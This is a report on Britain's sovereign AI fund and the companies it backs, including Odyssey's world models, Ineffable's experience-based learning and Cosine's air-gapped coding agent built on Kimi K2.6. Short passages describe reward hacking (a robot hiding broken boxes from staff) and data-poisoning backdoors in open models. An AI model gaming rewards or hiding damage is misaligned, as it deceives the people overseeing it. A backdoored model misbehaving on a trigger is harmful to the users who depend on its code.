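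The 20 hours are impressive only because of the earlier video training. A model that already knows how traffic and objects tend to move should need few examples to learn how to steer. This is the strongest argument for world models, because demonstrations on real robots are slow and expensive to collect. A successful demonstration shows that a machine can do a task, but a warehouse operator would also want to know how often it fails.

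In another test Cameron has described, two robot arms had to turn on a lamp. The model worked out that the lamp first had to be plugged in. When one arm could not turn the plug the right way, it passed the plug to the other. The computing cost about 20 cents, according to the South Korean report *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다* (송, 2026). A robot that did one such task a minute would need $12 of computing an hour, close to the cost of a low-paid worker in many countries. Cameron expects the cost to fall as the company learns to run the model more efficiently.

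Cameron also expects robots to rely on models in distant data centres, because a model small enough to run inside the robot will always be less capable. The delay could be a problem, since a robot may have to react before an answer arrives. A dropped box, for example, falls about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Cameron replies that factories can use fast wired connections and household robots can move slowly, but neither solution helps a car or drone with a poor signal.

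#### Customers, money and rivals

More than ten makers of robots and similar machines licensed Odyssey-3 in its first two months, 송 reported. Odyssey has not named most of them or said what they pay.

Odyssey raised $18 million in November 2024 (Cameron, 2024, *A new frontier for generative models*). In June 2026, two months after it received its supercomputer time, it raised another $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). Natural Capital led the second round, and Amazon and the investment arms of AMD and Nvidia took part (Air Street Press; The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026).

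Some of these investors are also suppliers or competitors. Odyssey trained its latest model on Amazon's Trainium 3 chips. Nvidia has its own Cosmos models, and in September AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion for World Labs, another company that builds world models.

### Ineffable Intelligence: learning without human examples

David Silver, a professor at University College London, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until he left to run Ineffable. He aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience.

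In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, sees the result and receives a reward, which is simply a number. It then adjusts itself to make rewarding actions more likely. Because an action may pay off only later, the system tries to maximise the return, the total of all future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the box-stacking robot gets a reward of 1 when a box lands safely, and γ is 0.9. A good grip ten steps before the reward is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the system can learn to grip well even though nobody rewards the grip itself.

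#### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

To build AlphaGo, the program that made Silver well known, DeepMind first trained a network on 30 million positions from games between strong Go players, until it could predict the human move 57 per cent of the time. The program then improved by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the program that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

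AlphaZero's network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability *p* for each legal move, and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program used the network to guide a search through 800 possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, and produced an improved set of probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the program knew the actual result, *z*. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

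(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

together with a small term that stops the parameters growing too large. The first part is small when the network predicted the result correctly. The second is small when its first guess agreed with the search. A better network makes the search better, which in turn gives the network something better to copy.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

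#### Silver's case for experience

Silver and Sutton set out the general argument in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that developers have already used most of the best human data, and that a system that learns by imitating people will struggle to go beyond what people know. In their view, a system that learns from experience can always produce more of it, and the experience becomes more informative as the system improves.

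The essay describes agents that differ from chatbots in several ways. They would learn over months or years instead of treating each conversation separately. They would act on the world directly, for example by running experiments, and would not have to reason in human language. Their rewards would come from results, such as how a cake tastes, rather than from a person's guess after reading the recipe.

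Silver and Sutton also point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a computer checking each one. In 2024 AlphaProof and a second system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Most leading AI developers now use reinforcement learning after training on human writing. Ineffable would leave out the human writing, as The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* explains. Silver regards language models as a fast route to intelligence that is flawed by its reliance on human knowledge, according to BusinessCloud. AlphaProof is weaker evidence for Ineffable's approach than it may seem, because it also began with human material, in the form of proofs and a language model trained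 on text. AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence that leaving out human examples can help, but it learned only a board game.

#### What would count as winning?

Go has a clear reward because its rules determine who won, but most valuable tasks don't have one. Nobody can write a simple formula for a well-run hospital or an important scientific idea, and a system that maximises a poor substitute may do something useless or harmful. Odyssey's camera-spinning agent is a mild example. A warehouse robot rewarded for each box it stacks might crush the ones at the bottom.

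Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards, such as exam results, heart rate or energy use. Occasional feedback from the people it serves could teach the system which of them matter. Suppose the robot can stack 100 boxes an hour and damage ten, or stack 80 and damage one. If it earns one point for each box stacked and loses one for each box damaged, the fast method scores 90 and the careful one 79, so the robot works fast. When staff complain, the system raises the penalty to five points. The fast method now scores 50 and the careful one 75, so the robot slows down.

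This works well for tasks whose results appear quickly and are easy to notice. It works less well if customers discover the damage weeks later, or if the robot learns to hide broken boxes where staff will not see them. It also brings human judgement back into the training, along with the noisy feedback that makes Cursive's task difficult.

Games have another advantage that the essay's reply does not cover. When AlphaZero played itself, one side usually won even if both played badly, so it could learn from every decisive game. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never stack a box. If success took ten correct choices in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance, the robot would succeed by luck once in 10 billion attempts. Human examples are valuable largely because they get a system past this stage. Without them, Ineffable would need to set easier tasks first or reward partial progress.

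Practice is also much slower outside games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A robot that made one attempt a minute would need 84 years to make that many, and a laboratory experiment can take weeks. Silver therefore plans to train agents in simulations, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind Veteran Secures $1.1 Billion to Build Self-Learning AI*. Cameron hopes that world models like Odyssey's will supply this kind of environment.

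An agent that practises in a simulation can also learn the simulation's mistakes. Sutton has since gone further, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" and arguing that agents have to keep learning after they leave a simulator because the world is far more complex than any simulation. Simulation is likely to work best where people already understand the rules well, as in mathematics, computer programming and parts of engineering. Ineffable will face a harder test in a field such as biology, where scientists are still trying to discover the rules.

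#### Progress up to December 2026

Ineffable has spent its first year hiring people and securing computing power, and does not appear to have released a system or published a result. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Google and Nvidia are both investors in the company, so some of their money will probably come back as sales. The fund also offered Ineffable time on British supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026).

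In September the company gave six new recruits the title of "cofounder," according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached the top level at the strategy game StarCraft II. That experience is relevant because StarCraft players cannot see the whole map and must choose among far more actions than Go players. But AlphaStar started by imitating human games.

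Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of the six founded the company. Kahn found that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, had set it up in November 2025, and that Silver became a director in January. A spokesperson told Kahn that Rose was a friend who had helped Silver get started.

#### A $1.1 billion seed round

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed round in European history. The American firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, which valued the company at $5.1 billion, according to *Ex-DeepMind researcher raises $1.1B seed round for London AI startup Ineffable Intelligence* (2026). The valuation probably includes the new money, since The Decoder had earlier reported plans to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $4 billion.

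The British Business Bank, a government-owned development bank, invested $20 million, which would buy about 0.4 per cent of the company. Sovereign AI separately invested an undisclosed sum.

The fund's share is almost certainly very small. UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* converts the $1.1 billion at about $1.35 to the pound. At that rate, £10 million, the top of the fund's typical range, is worth $13.5 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the company at its $5.1 billion valuation. An investment of £1 million would have bought about 0.03 per cent. The government says that "every company's circumstances will be different", so the fund may have gone above its usual range, but even £20 million would have bought only about half of one per cent.

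## What sovereign means: Cosine and the harder cases

Ministers and founders use "sovereign" in at least four ways. It can mean that a company is based in Britain, that British people own or control it, that its product works without foreign suppliers, or that the state could rely on it in a crisis. A company can meet some of these definitions but not others. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. A firm with only British shareholders may sell software that would stop working if OpenAI cut off access.

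Something close to that happened in June 2026, when a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hazell explains that Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from all its customers. A newer version of Fable was on public sale by December, but British companies that had started building on Fable 5 lost it overnight, and British ownership did not protect them.

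### Cosine: a coding agent that works offline

Alistair Pullen and Yang Li founded Cosine in 2022. It sells AI coding agents to organisations that cannot send their code to outside servers, including some involved in Britain's nuclear deterrent, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026).

Most coding agents send parts of a customer's code over the internet to a model in somebody else's data centre. An air-gapped agent runs on computers with no outside connection. Cosine's *AI engineering that stays under your control* describes how the source code, instructions and logs all stay inside the customer's network.

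Suppose a bank asks the agent to fix a program that miscalculates interest in leap years. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The agent searches the bank's code for files that deal with interest and dates, because the whole codebase is too large for the model to read at once.
2. It reads those files and plans a change.
3. It edits the code.
4. It runs the program's tests on the bank's own machines. If one fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again.
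5. A human engineer checks the result.

Pullen (2025), in *Genie 2.0*, describes the same cycle of searching, planning, editing and testing in an earlier version of the product.

None of these steps requires the internet, but working offline has drawbacks. The agent can't look up documentation or download missing software, so the customer has to keep copies of both. Somebody has to bring in each new version of the model by hand. The hardware is also expensive. Cosine's current model, Lumen Outpost, takes up about 595 gigabytes. Cosine's *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026) recommends spreading it across several GPUs, and its example uses eight, which puts about 74 gigabytes on each. An H100 has 80, which leaves very little room for caches, so a customer would realistically need newer chips.

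#### Why old code needs extra training

Many banks still depend on programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. AI models learn to program mostly from public code, and little of it is in COBOL. To make up for this, Cosine turns human-written code into many tasks that a computer can check, according to its *Introducing Lumen Outpost*. A developer could, for example, delete part of a working program, ask the model to replace it, and reward the model if the program passes its original tests.

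Training on a customer's own code can give a model information that no public source contains. A bank may have used a field called "STAT-7" since the 1980s to mark customers who are behind on a loan. A model trained on thousands of the bank's files would probably interpret the field correctly, while a general model would have to find the definition every time and might get it wrong. Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* offers this kind of training, and the company adapted an open model for a large investment bank in 2025. The trained model may contain traces of confidential code, so the bank has to guard it as carefully as the code itself.

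#### How good the models are

Tech.eu wrote in April that Cosine's models had beaten those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek on independent coding tests two years running. The best-known result is the August 2024 score of Genie, Cosine's first agent, on SWE-bench. This test gives a model real problem reports from public software projects and checks whether its fixes pass the projects' tests. Cosine's *Technical Report* says Genie solved 30.08 per cent of the problems. The previous record was 19 per cent, according to Startups Magazine's *YCombinator’s Cosine unveils AI 22x more advanced than GPT-4*.

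However, Genie was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that Cosine had trained further, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Latent Space. Cosine's data clearly improved the model, but Cosine relied on OpenAI's technology to beat OpenAI.

The score is also well out of date. Genie solved 44 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of problems that people had checked. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download, solves 80.2 per cent, according to NVIDIA (2026).

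Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026), from May, compares the company's current model with Kimi K2.6 and several American models.

| Measure | Lumen Outpost | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within three attempts, mainly in less common languages | 53.9% | 48.3% | 47.4% | 44.9% |
| Quality of the code | 25.4% | 19.8% | 25.0% | 16.3% |
| Working style, such as clear updates | 29.4% | 22.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% |
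| Cost per solved problem | $7.90 | $8.20 | $28.41 | $17.79 |

Cosine wrote all three tests and trained the model to improve on the qualities they measure, so a lead is not surprising. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, although Pullen names Anthropic's Claude Code as a product Cosine's customers would otherwise want. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since May, so Outpost may no longer lead. Almost all the saving over GPT-5.5 comes from using Kimi, which costs $8.20 per solved problem without any help from Cosine.

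The results for individual languages are less certain still. Outpost scored 63.2 per cent in Fortran, an old language for scientific work, against Kimi's 52.2, but 68.8 per cent in COBOL against Kimi's 70.8. Cosine attributes the fall in COBOL to the language's procedural style, in which programs are written as a series of instructions, but it describes Fortran as procedural too. Chance is a simpler explanation. The test has 750 "slots" across 13 languages, or about 58 per language on average. If each language had that many problems, the fall in COBOL would amount to about one problem and the gain in Fortran to about six.

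### How British is the model?

Cosine openly acknowledges that Lumen Outpost is Kimi K2.6 with some extra training. It trained a small set of additional parameters and merged them into Moonshot's trillion-parameter model. Most of Outpost's knowledge therefore comes from training in China. Kimi's design goes back to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

This version is dated 27 April 2026. Eleven days earlier, the UK government described Cosine's technology as "developed, deployed and operated under full UK control". A British customer running an air-gapped copy controls how it is deployed and operated, but Outpost was not developed under full UK control.

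Cosine's next model, Lumen Sovereign, is supposed to fix this. Cosine is training it on Isambard-AI, using computing time from the fund. In April, Tech.eu wrote that this would allow a model with "no foreign dependency at any stage". Cosine's *Building frontier model intelligence* describes the model as built "from the ground up".

Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) describes a more modest technical plan, which is to "upcycle" an existing mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. Upcycling usually means copying parameters from a trained model into a larger one, then training the copies until they learn different things. Cosine also plans "continual pre-training", or further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Lumen Sovereign will therefore almost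 certainly start from another developer's parameters.

Cosine does not name the starting model. It can't be an unmodified Kimi K2.6, because Cosine plans to expand its model to a trillion parameters and Kimi already has that many. The model is probably still Chinese, since most of the best open-weight models are.

The amount of computing supports this reading. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* gives Lumen Sovereign 49.2 billion active parameters, the number it uses for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. At the 583 trillion operations a second that Finn measured on each Isambard-AI chip, Cosine's 500,000 GPU-hours would cover about 3.6 trillion tokens, and fewer in practice. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which is smaller, on 14.8 trillion tokens and reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Cosine could train a model of this size from scratch,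 but the result would probably be much worse than a model it could download.

Building on an open model is a sensible use of a limited budget. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who leads AI research at Thomson Reuters, says in Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access* that spending a billion dollars to build a model from scratch "might just produce something that is competitive". His team instead improved an existing model using the company's own data, and reports that the model kept its general abilities.

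#### What control a borrowed model gives

Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of Kimi that runs on a British company's own computers. In this respect, a Chinese model on an air-gapped machine is safer than a US model on an American company's servers, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed.

Moonshot has not published its training data, so Cosine cannot fully check what the model learned. Someone could have planted a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular phrase. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Cosine's extra training might not remove a backdoor that nobody knew about. An air gap would stop the model from sending secrets out, but not from writing faulty code.

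Cosine also depends on foreign developers to keep publishing good models. If they stopped, it could keep using the old ones, but these would fall behind. US policy could cause problems sooner. The US has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models, and Rogoyski and Woodward, two researchers at the University of Surrey, warn that it could ask its allies to do the same. A British defence company that also sells to the Pentagon would find that request hard to refuse.

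#### What the coalition has agreed to

According to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026), BT, HSBC, Lloyds, BAE Systems and others have each signed a memorandum of understanding to help define Lumen Sovereign's uses, security requirements and governance standards. Cosine's announcement does not mention any commitment to buy the model. The London Stock Exchange Group, a member of the group, stresses in *Building sovereign AI capability through trusted partnerships* (LSEG, 2026) that firms should remain free to choose their technology suppliers.

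In June, Cosine aimed to deliver the model by late 2026. Under its current roadmap, coalition members get early access in the last quarter of 2026, and the commercial launch follows in the first quarter of 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot yet test Cosine's main claim to sovereignty.

### Who owns Cosine?

Cosine is the trading name of Buildt AI Limited, according to its *Terms and Conditions*. Buildt AI Limited is a British company with an American parent, although Tech.eu described Cosine's platform as "built, owned, and operated entirely in Britain". The Companies House entry *BUILDT AI LIMITED* lists Buildt Inc. of Delaware as the holder of at least 75 per cent of the votes, with the right to appoint or remove directors. The notice of this control is dated December 2022.

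Americans do not necessarily control the business. The register does not show who owns Buildt Inc., and Pullen and Li may well hold most of it. British start-ups often set up a Delaware parent because American investors prefer one, and Y Combinator was an early backer of Cosine. But a buyer could take over Cosine by purchasing the parent in the United States. If Sovereign AI joins the next funding round, it will probably buy shares in that American company too, unless Cosine first moves its parent to Britain. The fund offers to pay the legal fees for such a move.

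### The tests applied to all eight

| Company | Where it works | Known owners or investors | Important foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | London | European and American venture funds, Sovereign AI | Chipmakers in the US, South Korea and the Netherlands |
| Prima Mente | London, San Francisco and Dubai | Unclear | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company |
| Cosine | London | Delaware parent company | Moonshot AI |
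| Cursive | UK | Unclear | Nvidia, through Isambard-AI |
| Doubleword | London | Dawn Capital and others | Chinese model developers, American chipmakers |
| Twig Bio | London | Unclear | Intel, through the Dawn supercomputer |
| Odyssey | UK and California | Natural Capital, Amazon, and the investment arms of AMD and Nvidia | Amazon, for training chips |
| Ineffable | London | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Google, Nvidia and two British state investors | Google Cloud and Nvidia |

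All eight have a real base in Britain, but none works without foreign technology.

Odyssey is the hardest company to call British, although its founders are British. It could move its UK research team to California without changing its owners or its product. The government described world models as useful for defence, and if the British army came to depend on Odyssey's models, it would need to know which country's export rules applied to them.

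Prima Mente also works in several countries, but the crisis test matters less for a company that studies dementia. It matters more who profits from a successful test or drug and who controls the data from British patients, and having an office in San Francisco doesn't determine either.

Having mostly American investors does not make Ineffable an American-owned company. If its $5.1 billion valuation includes the $1.1 billion it raised, the investors in that round together own about 22 per cent. Ineffable is also an English company, according to CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd* (2026). Its dependence on Google is a more immediate problem for sovereignty. A US order that stopped Google from renting chips to foreign AI developers could halt Ineffable's training even if its ownership did not change.

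Doubleword is almost the opposite of a typical national champion, because very little of the technology it will run for the government is British. The models and the chips come from elsewhere. But the government can keep copies of the models, run them on machines in Britain and replace one with another, which gives it considerable protection against a sudden cut-off.

Isambard-AI has the same strengths and weaknesses. Its Nvidia chips would keep working if the United States banned further exports, but the UK would struggle to get spare parts and, eventually, a replacement. The machine could help in a crisis lasting months but would be much less useful in one lasting ten years.

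### Leverage instead of self-sufficiency

Wise does not claim that Britain can make everything itself. In an interview summarised in Anglofuturism's *James Wise*, he describes three levels of sovereignty:

- Resilience means that nobody can turn off Britain's chips overnight. It requires three or four suppliers, not chips made only in Britain.
- Economic sovereignty means that people in Britain share in the profits. Wise does not see DeepMind's sale to Google as a simple loss, because it kept its team in London, paid taxes and attracted billions of pounds from its owner.
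- The "full-stack" version means a company that is British in law and aligned with the British state.

Wise defines sovereignty as "having enough power to mean no one can turn you off". Wise argues that complete self-sufficiency is out of reach because producing a single token with a GPT model draws on about 35 countries. The machines that make advanced chips come from ASML in the Netherlands, and the quartz comes from one mine in North Carolina. Even Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, cannot make a chip alone.

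The idea is that Britain should be so good at a few things that other countries need it as much as it needs them. Wise's example is that if Britain led the world in AI healthcare and was treating Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a cough, Huang "is not going to turn the chips off". Hazell reports that Narayan argued similarly in June that Britain needs enough leverage to make its own choices about the most important technologies.

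This is much more realistic than trying to copy the whole supply chain, and the eight companies make more sense as attempts to gain leverage than as parts of an independent British industry. But the withdrawal of Fable 5 exposes a weakness in the argument. Anthropic objected to the order but still switched off its models, so Britain would need leverage over the US government as well as the companies it regulates.

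Having several suppliers doesn't fully solve this either. The UK's public supercomputers use chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which protects them if one company raises its prices or runs short. But all three companies are American, so one US export restriction could cover them all. The government's plan to spend £400 million on specialised chips could help more if British designers win some of the orders, although they would still need foreign factories to make the chips.

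Leverage also depends on who owns the company that has it. Arm is probably Britain's strongest example, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it and its shares trade in New York.

In September, Cosine, BT and other companies called for at least £20 billion of government support over five years, 40 times the size of the fund, including for British computing, power and data centres. In an open letter reported by Woollacott (2026) in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, they argued that countries without these would depend on decisions made elsewhere. Some signatories would probably compete for the money. The signatories also include the American company HPE and the British arms of Italian and Spanish groups, so even these companies did not equate sovereignty with British ownership. In *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, Giacomelli (2026) emphasises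 operational control of the AI behind public services.

### What could stop a sale or a move abroad

A company that gives Britain leverage can later be sold, and a small shareholding does not normally let the fund prevent the sale. Under English company law, a shareholder needs more than 25 per cent of the votes to block major decisions such as rewriting the company's constitution. The fund probably owns well under one per cent of Ineffable. Venture deals also commonly include "drag-along" rights, which let the majority force small shareholders to join a sale. Britain could lose the company even though the fund would make money from the sale.

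An investor with one per cent can still negotiate a contractual veto over a sale or a transfer of patents, if the founders and other investors accept it. The government has special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce that protect British control of both. It has not disclosed whether Sovereign AI obtained anything similar from Callosum or Ineffable, whether it has a seat on either board, or whether a company that moves abroad must repay the value of its supercomputer time. The rights of first refusal appear to cover new investment and not a takeover. Strong vetoes may also deter later investors, who could not freely sell the company.

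The main legal protection is the National Security and Investment Act 2021. It lets ministers block or reverse a takeover, or attach conditions such as keeping certain work in Britain. In 17 sensitive sectors, a buyer must get approval before its stake passes 25 per cent, and a deal without that approval has no legal effect. Ministers can also review deals in other sectors and deals for technology alone. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to a Chinese firm, and ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of its stake in a Welsh factory.

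AI is one of the 17 sectors, but the original rules covered only AI used for advanced robotics, cyber security, or identifying or tracking things. Cosine's defence work would probably bring it under the Act, and Odyssey's robots and Twig Bio's engineered microbes might too. It is less clear whether the Act covers Cursive and Doubleword. Having a Delaware parent would not exempt Cosine, because the Act also applies to indirect takeovers of businesses that operate in the UK.

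Ministers can use the Act only to protect national security, not to keep jobs or profits in Britain, and they are less likely to worry about a buyer from an allied country. Japan's SoftBank was able to buy Graphcore, a Bristol designer of AI chips, in 2024. The Act deals with changes of control, so it would not stop a company from gradually doing more of its hiring in California. Export controls might prevent the company from transferring military technology, but its staff could still leave.

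In an emergency, the government could go further and use temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to requisition property, presumably including computers and copies of a model. These would be of little use without people who knew how to run them. For a department that depends on Cosine or Doubleword, trained staff and a working copy on its own machines would be better protection than a small stake in the company.

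## What state backing added to what the companies would have done anyway

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without public support. If a backed company hires 30 people and would have hired 25 of them anyway, the support added five jobs. Economists call the other 25 deadweight. Support can also cause displacement, where helping one organisation takes something away from another, for instance if a start-up uses supercomputer time that a university would otherwise have had.

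Nobody can observe what a backed company would have done without the backing, so evaluators compare it with similar companies that received none. This is difficult with a venture fund, which picks companies that already look strong. Suppose 60 per cent of the companies a fund picks would have raised a large funding round without its help, against 20 per cent of those it turns down. The fund would then appear to triple its companies' chances even if it had no effect on them.

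The case for Sovereign AI depends on four claims:

1. Promising British AI companies lack something they need in order to grow.
2. The state can supply it.
3. Having it changes what the companies do.
4. The public gets a share of the gain.

### What the companies lacked

Funding was generally available. UK AI start-ups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025 and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026, according to a DSIT statement in Computer Weekly's *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026). DSIT added that too many promising firms "still struggle to make the leap" from research to large-scale commercial success. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $7.9 billion, double the year before, but says British companies have too often had to raise money abroad.

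A funding gap can exist even when the total is large, because a few companies can take much of the money. Nscale, which builds data centres, raised $1.1 billion in a single round in 2025, and Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million. If the total includes both rounds, they make up more than a fifth of it. Foreign investors led both.

The funding gap seems to come later than the stage at which the fund usually invests. The law firm Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* argues that Britain has had enough seed funding, that its own capital "runs thin" at the growth stage, and that this fund "does not obviously fix that". Louis Taylor, then head of the British Business Bank, gave similar evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *Scaling up* (2024). He said young companies had more sources of finance than ten years earlier, while almost everyone acknowledged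 a gap for larger ones. But he still defended early support, because a few companies produce most of the success in venture capital, and a country that starts more companies has more chances of a very large one.

A company can lack British investors without being short of money. Taylor told the committee that British pension funds supply about 3 per cent of the UK's venture capital, while pension money makes up about 70 per cent in the United States. In the Anglofuturism interview, Wise similarly regrets that Canadians, Danes and Americans have shared in Britain's successes while very few British people have. That is a loss to British savers, but a shortage of British capital does not by itself prevent a company from growing, because an American investor's money pays an engineer in London just as well.

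There is better evidence that British AI companies are short of things other than money. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the Bennett School, a Cambridge policy institute, finds that they lack "anchor customers", large early buyers whose orders bring in revenue and show that a product works. Someone speaking for the fund in a Dailymotion video similarly said "it isn't really about the capital" and put more weight on procurement and data.

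### What the state could supply

#### The size of the cheques

Critics said from the start that the fund's investments were too small, but how fair that is depends on the round. The table shows how much of several rounds £10 million, the top of the fund's typical range, would cover. Sovereign AI took no part in Callosum's February round. The figures for Agon, a defence company the fund backed in November, come from Wraight (2026), *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*. Those for the chip designer Fractile, also backed in November, come from the Cabinet Office.

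| Round | Total raised | What £10 million would be |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum, February 2026 | £7.5 million | More than the whole round |
| Agon, November 2026 | $70 million | 19 per cent |
| Callosum, August 2026 | $100 million | 13 per cent |
| Fractile, November 2026 | Over £500 million | Under 2 per cent |
| Ineffable, April 2026 | $1.1 billion | 1.2 per cent |

Taylor had already conceded that the British Business Bank could add little to large rounds. When another British chip company raised £180 million, the bank could contribute at most about £10 million, which Taylor called "not a material amount of money".

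Wise's reply that a small cheque can change a company's course is convincing for a round like Callosum's in February. Wise also promised founders a "hotline to the British Business Bank" for larger rounds, Tech.eu reported, but the bank's cheques are small too. Its $20 million for Ineffable was under 2 per cent of the round. By comparison, Travers Smith points to the European Union's planned €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which is meant to lead rounds and invest €100 million or more at a time.

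Wise answered the critics again in May, on a Sifted podcast episode titled *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*. He was more conciliatory in the Anglofuturism interview, where he accepted as partly fair both the complaint that £500 million is far too small and the opposite complaint that the state should stay out entirely.

Ministers have since added money to the fund. In *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, Ingham (2026) expected another £60 million, but Wraight reports that the Chancellor announced £140 million. The typical investment was still £1 million to £10 million in late November, so the extra money will probably pay for more investments rather than larger ones.

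#### Speed

Travers Smith doubted that a public fund could keep up with private investors, since government and speed "are not natural bedfellows". Wise countered with the three-day decision he described at the launch. Kendall added that, according to Wise, the team had done in weeks what some venture funds would be proud to do in a year. The fund's speed was less impressive in Callosum's case if it promised the money in April and paid it in August.

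The speed of an investment is a poor guide to how much state backing adds. The quickest way to invest is to join a round after another investor has checked the company and agreed a price, but a company with such an investor is also the least likely to need the state. Sovereign AI would add more by committing first to a company that others were still unsure about, which normally takes longer.

#### Computing time and customers

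The state has a clearer advantage when it offers things private investors rarely can, such as time on a public supercomputer or a government contract. Westminster Brief reported that the government's spokesperson in the Lords said on 1 June that work to make the state an early customer was still "ongoing", and that public bodies do not choose suppliers purely by nationality. The first contracts did not come until six months later.

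### What changed at the companies

#### Ineffable: a round that did not need the state

Ineffable would almost certainly have raised its money without Sovereign AI. Two large American firms led the $1.1 billion round. The fund probably contributed about one per cent of it, and an investor of that size would have been easy to replace.

The fund might still have influenced where Ineffable works, but Silver was already a professor in London and the company was already English. The offer of public supercomputers could have mattered more, but an award the size of the average one to the six other companies would be worth £2.3 million, and Ineffable soon chose Google Cloud as a supplier. There is little sign that the investment changed what Ineffable did, though it may turn out to be a very good one for taxpayers.

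#### Callosum: four months is not a cause

Callosum raised $100 million four months after the government named it as the fund's first investment, and ten times what it had raised in February. There are at least three explanations:

- The state's approval reassured other investors.
- The other investors and the state noticed the same promising company at about the same time.
- Callosum was already planning a large round, and the fund arranged to join it.

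Taylor's evidence gives some support to the idea that state backing reassures investors. He said that fund managers treat the British Business Bank's money as a "kitemark of quality", because the market knows the bank has checked them properly. But he was describing his own bank's effect on funds rather than start-ups. *Sovereign AI Fund*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), leaves open whether having the state as a shareholder will make later funding rounds easier or more complicated.

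The timing fits the other two explanations at least as well. Plural had backed Callosum before the fund did, and talks about the larger round were under way by May. Odyssey raised $310 million only two months after its award, although the state had bought no shares in it. Investors were eager to fund AI companies in mid-2026, whether or not the state had also invested.

The timing of Atomico's talks with Callosum would be better evidence, but it is hard for an outsider to find out. The state's backing probably helped if Atomico first contacted Callosum or raised its offer after 16 April, and probably didn't if Atomico had already made an offer in March.

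#### The companies with computing time

The six other companies received free computing, which was scarce. By June, applicants had asked for about 22 times as many GPU-hours as the six were given in April. How much the award added depends on whether each company could have afforded to buy computing elsewhere, which the demand for free GPU-hours doesn't show.

Odyssey could easily have paid for the computing itself after June. An average award was worth about one per cent of the money it raised that month, so the award probably let it start some experiments a few months earlier. Twig Bio's published work on CANOPY used only about £7,000 worth of computing at the fund's valuation, so cost did not hold the work back.

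Prima Mente is a stronger case, because it wants to train models that need millions of GPU-hours. It also buys computing from Nebius. If it used the free hours to replace some of those purchases, the award saved it money, and what the award added depends on how the company used the savings. If it used the free hours to run experiments it would otherwise have cancelled, the award added that research.

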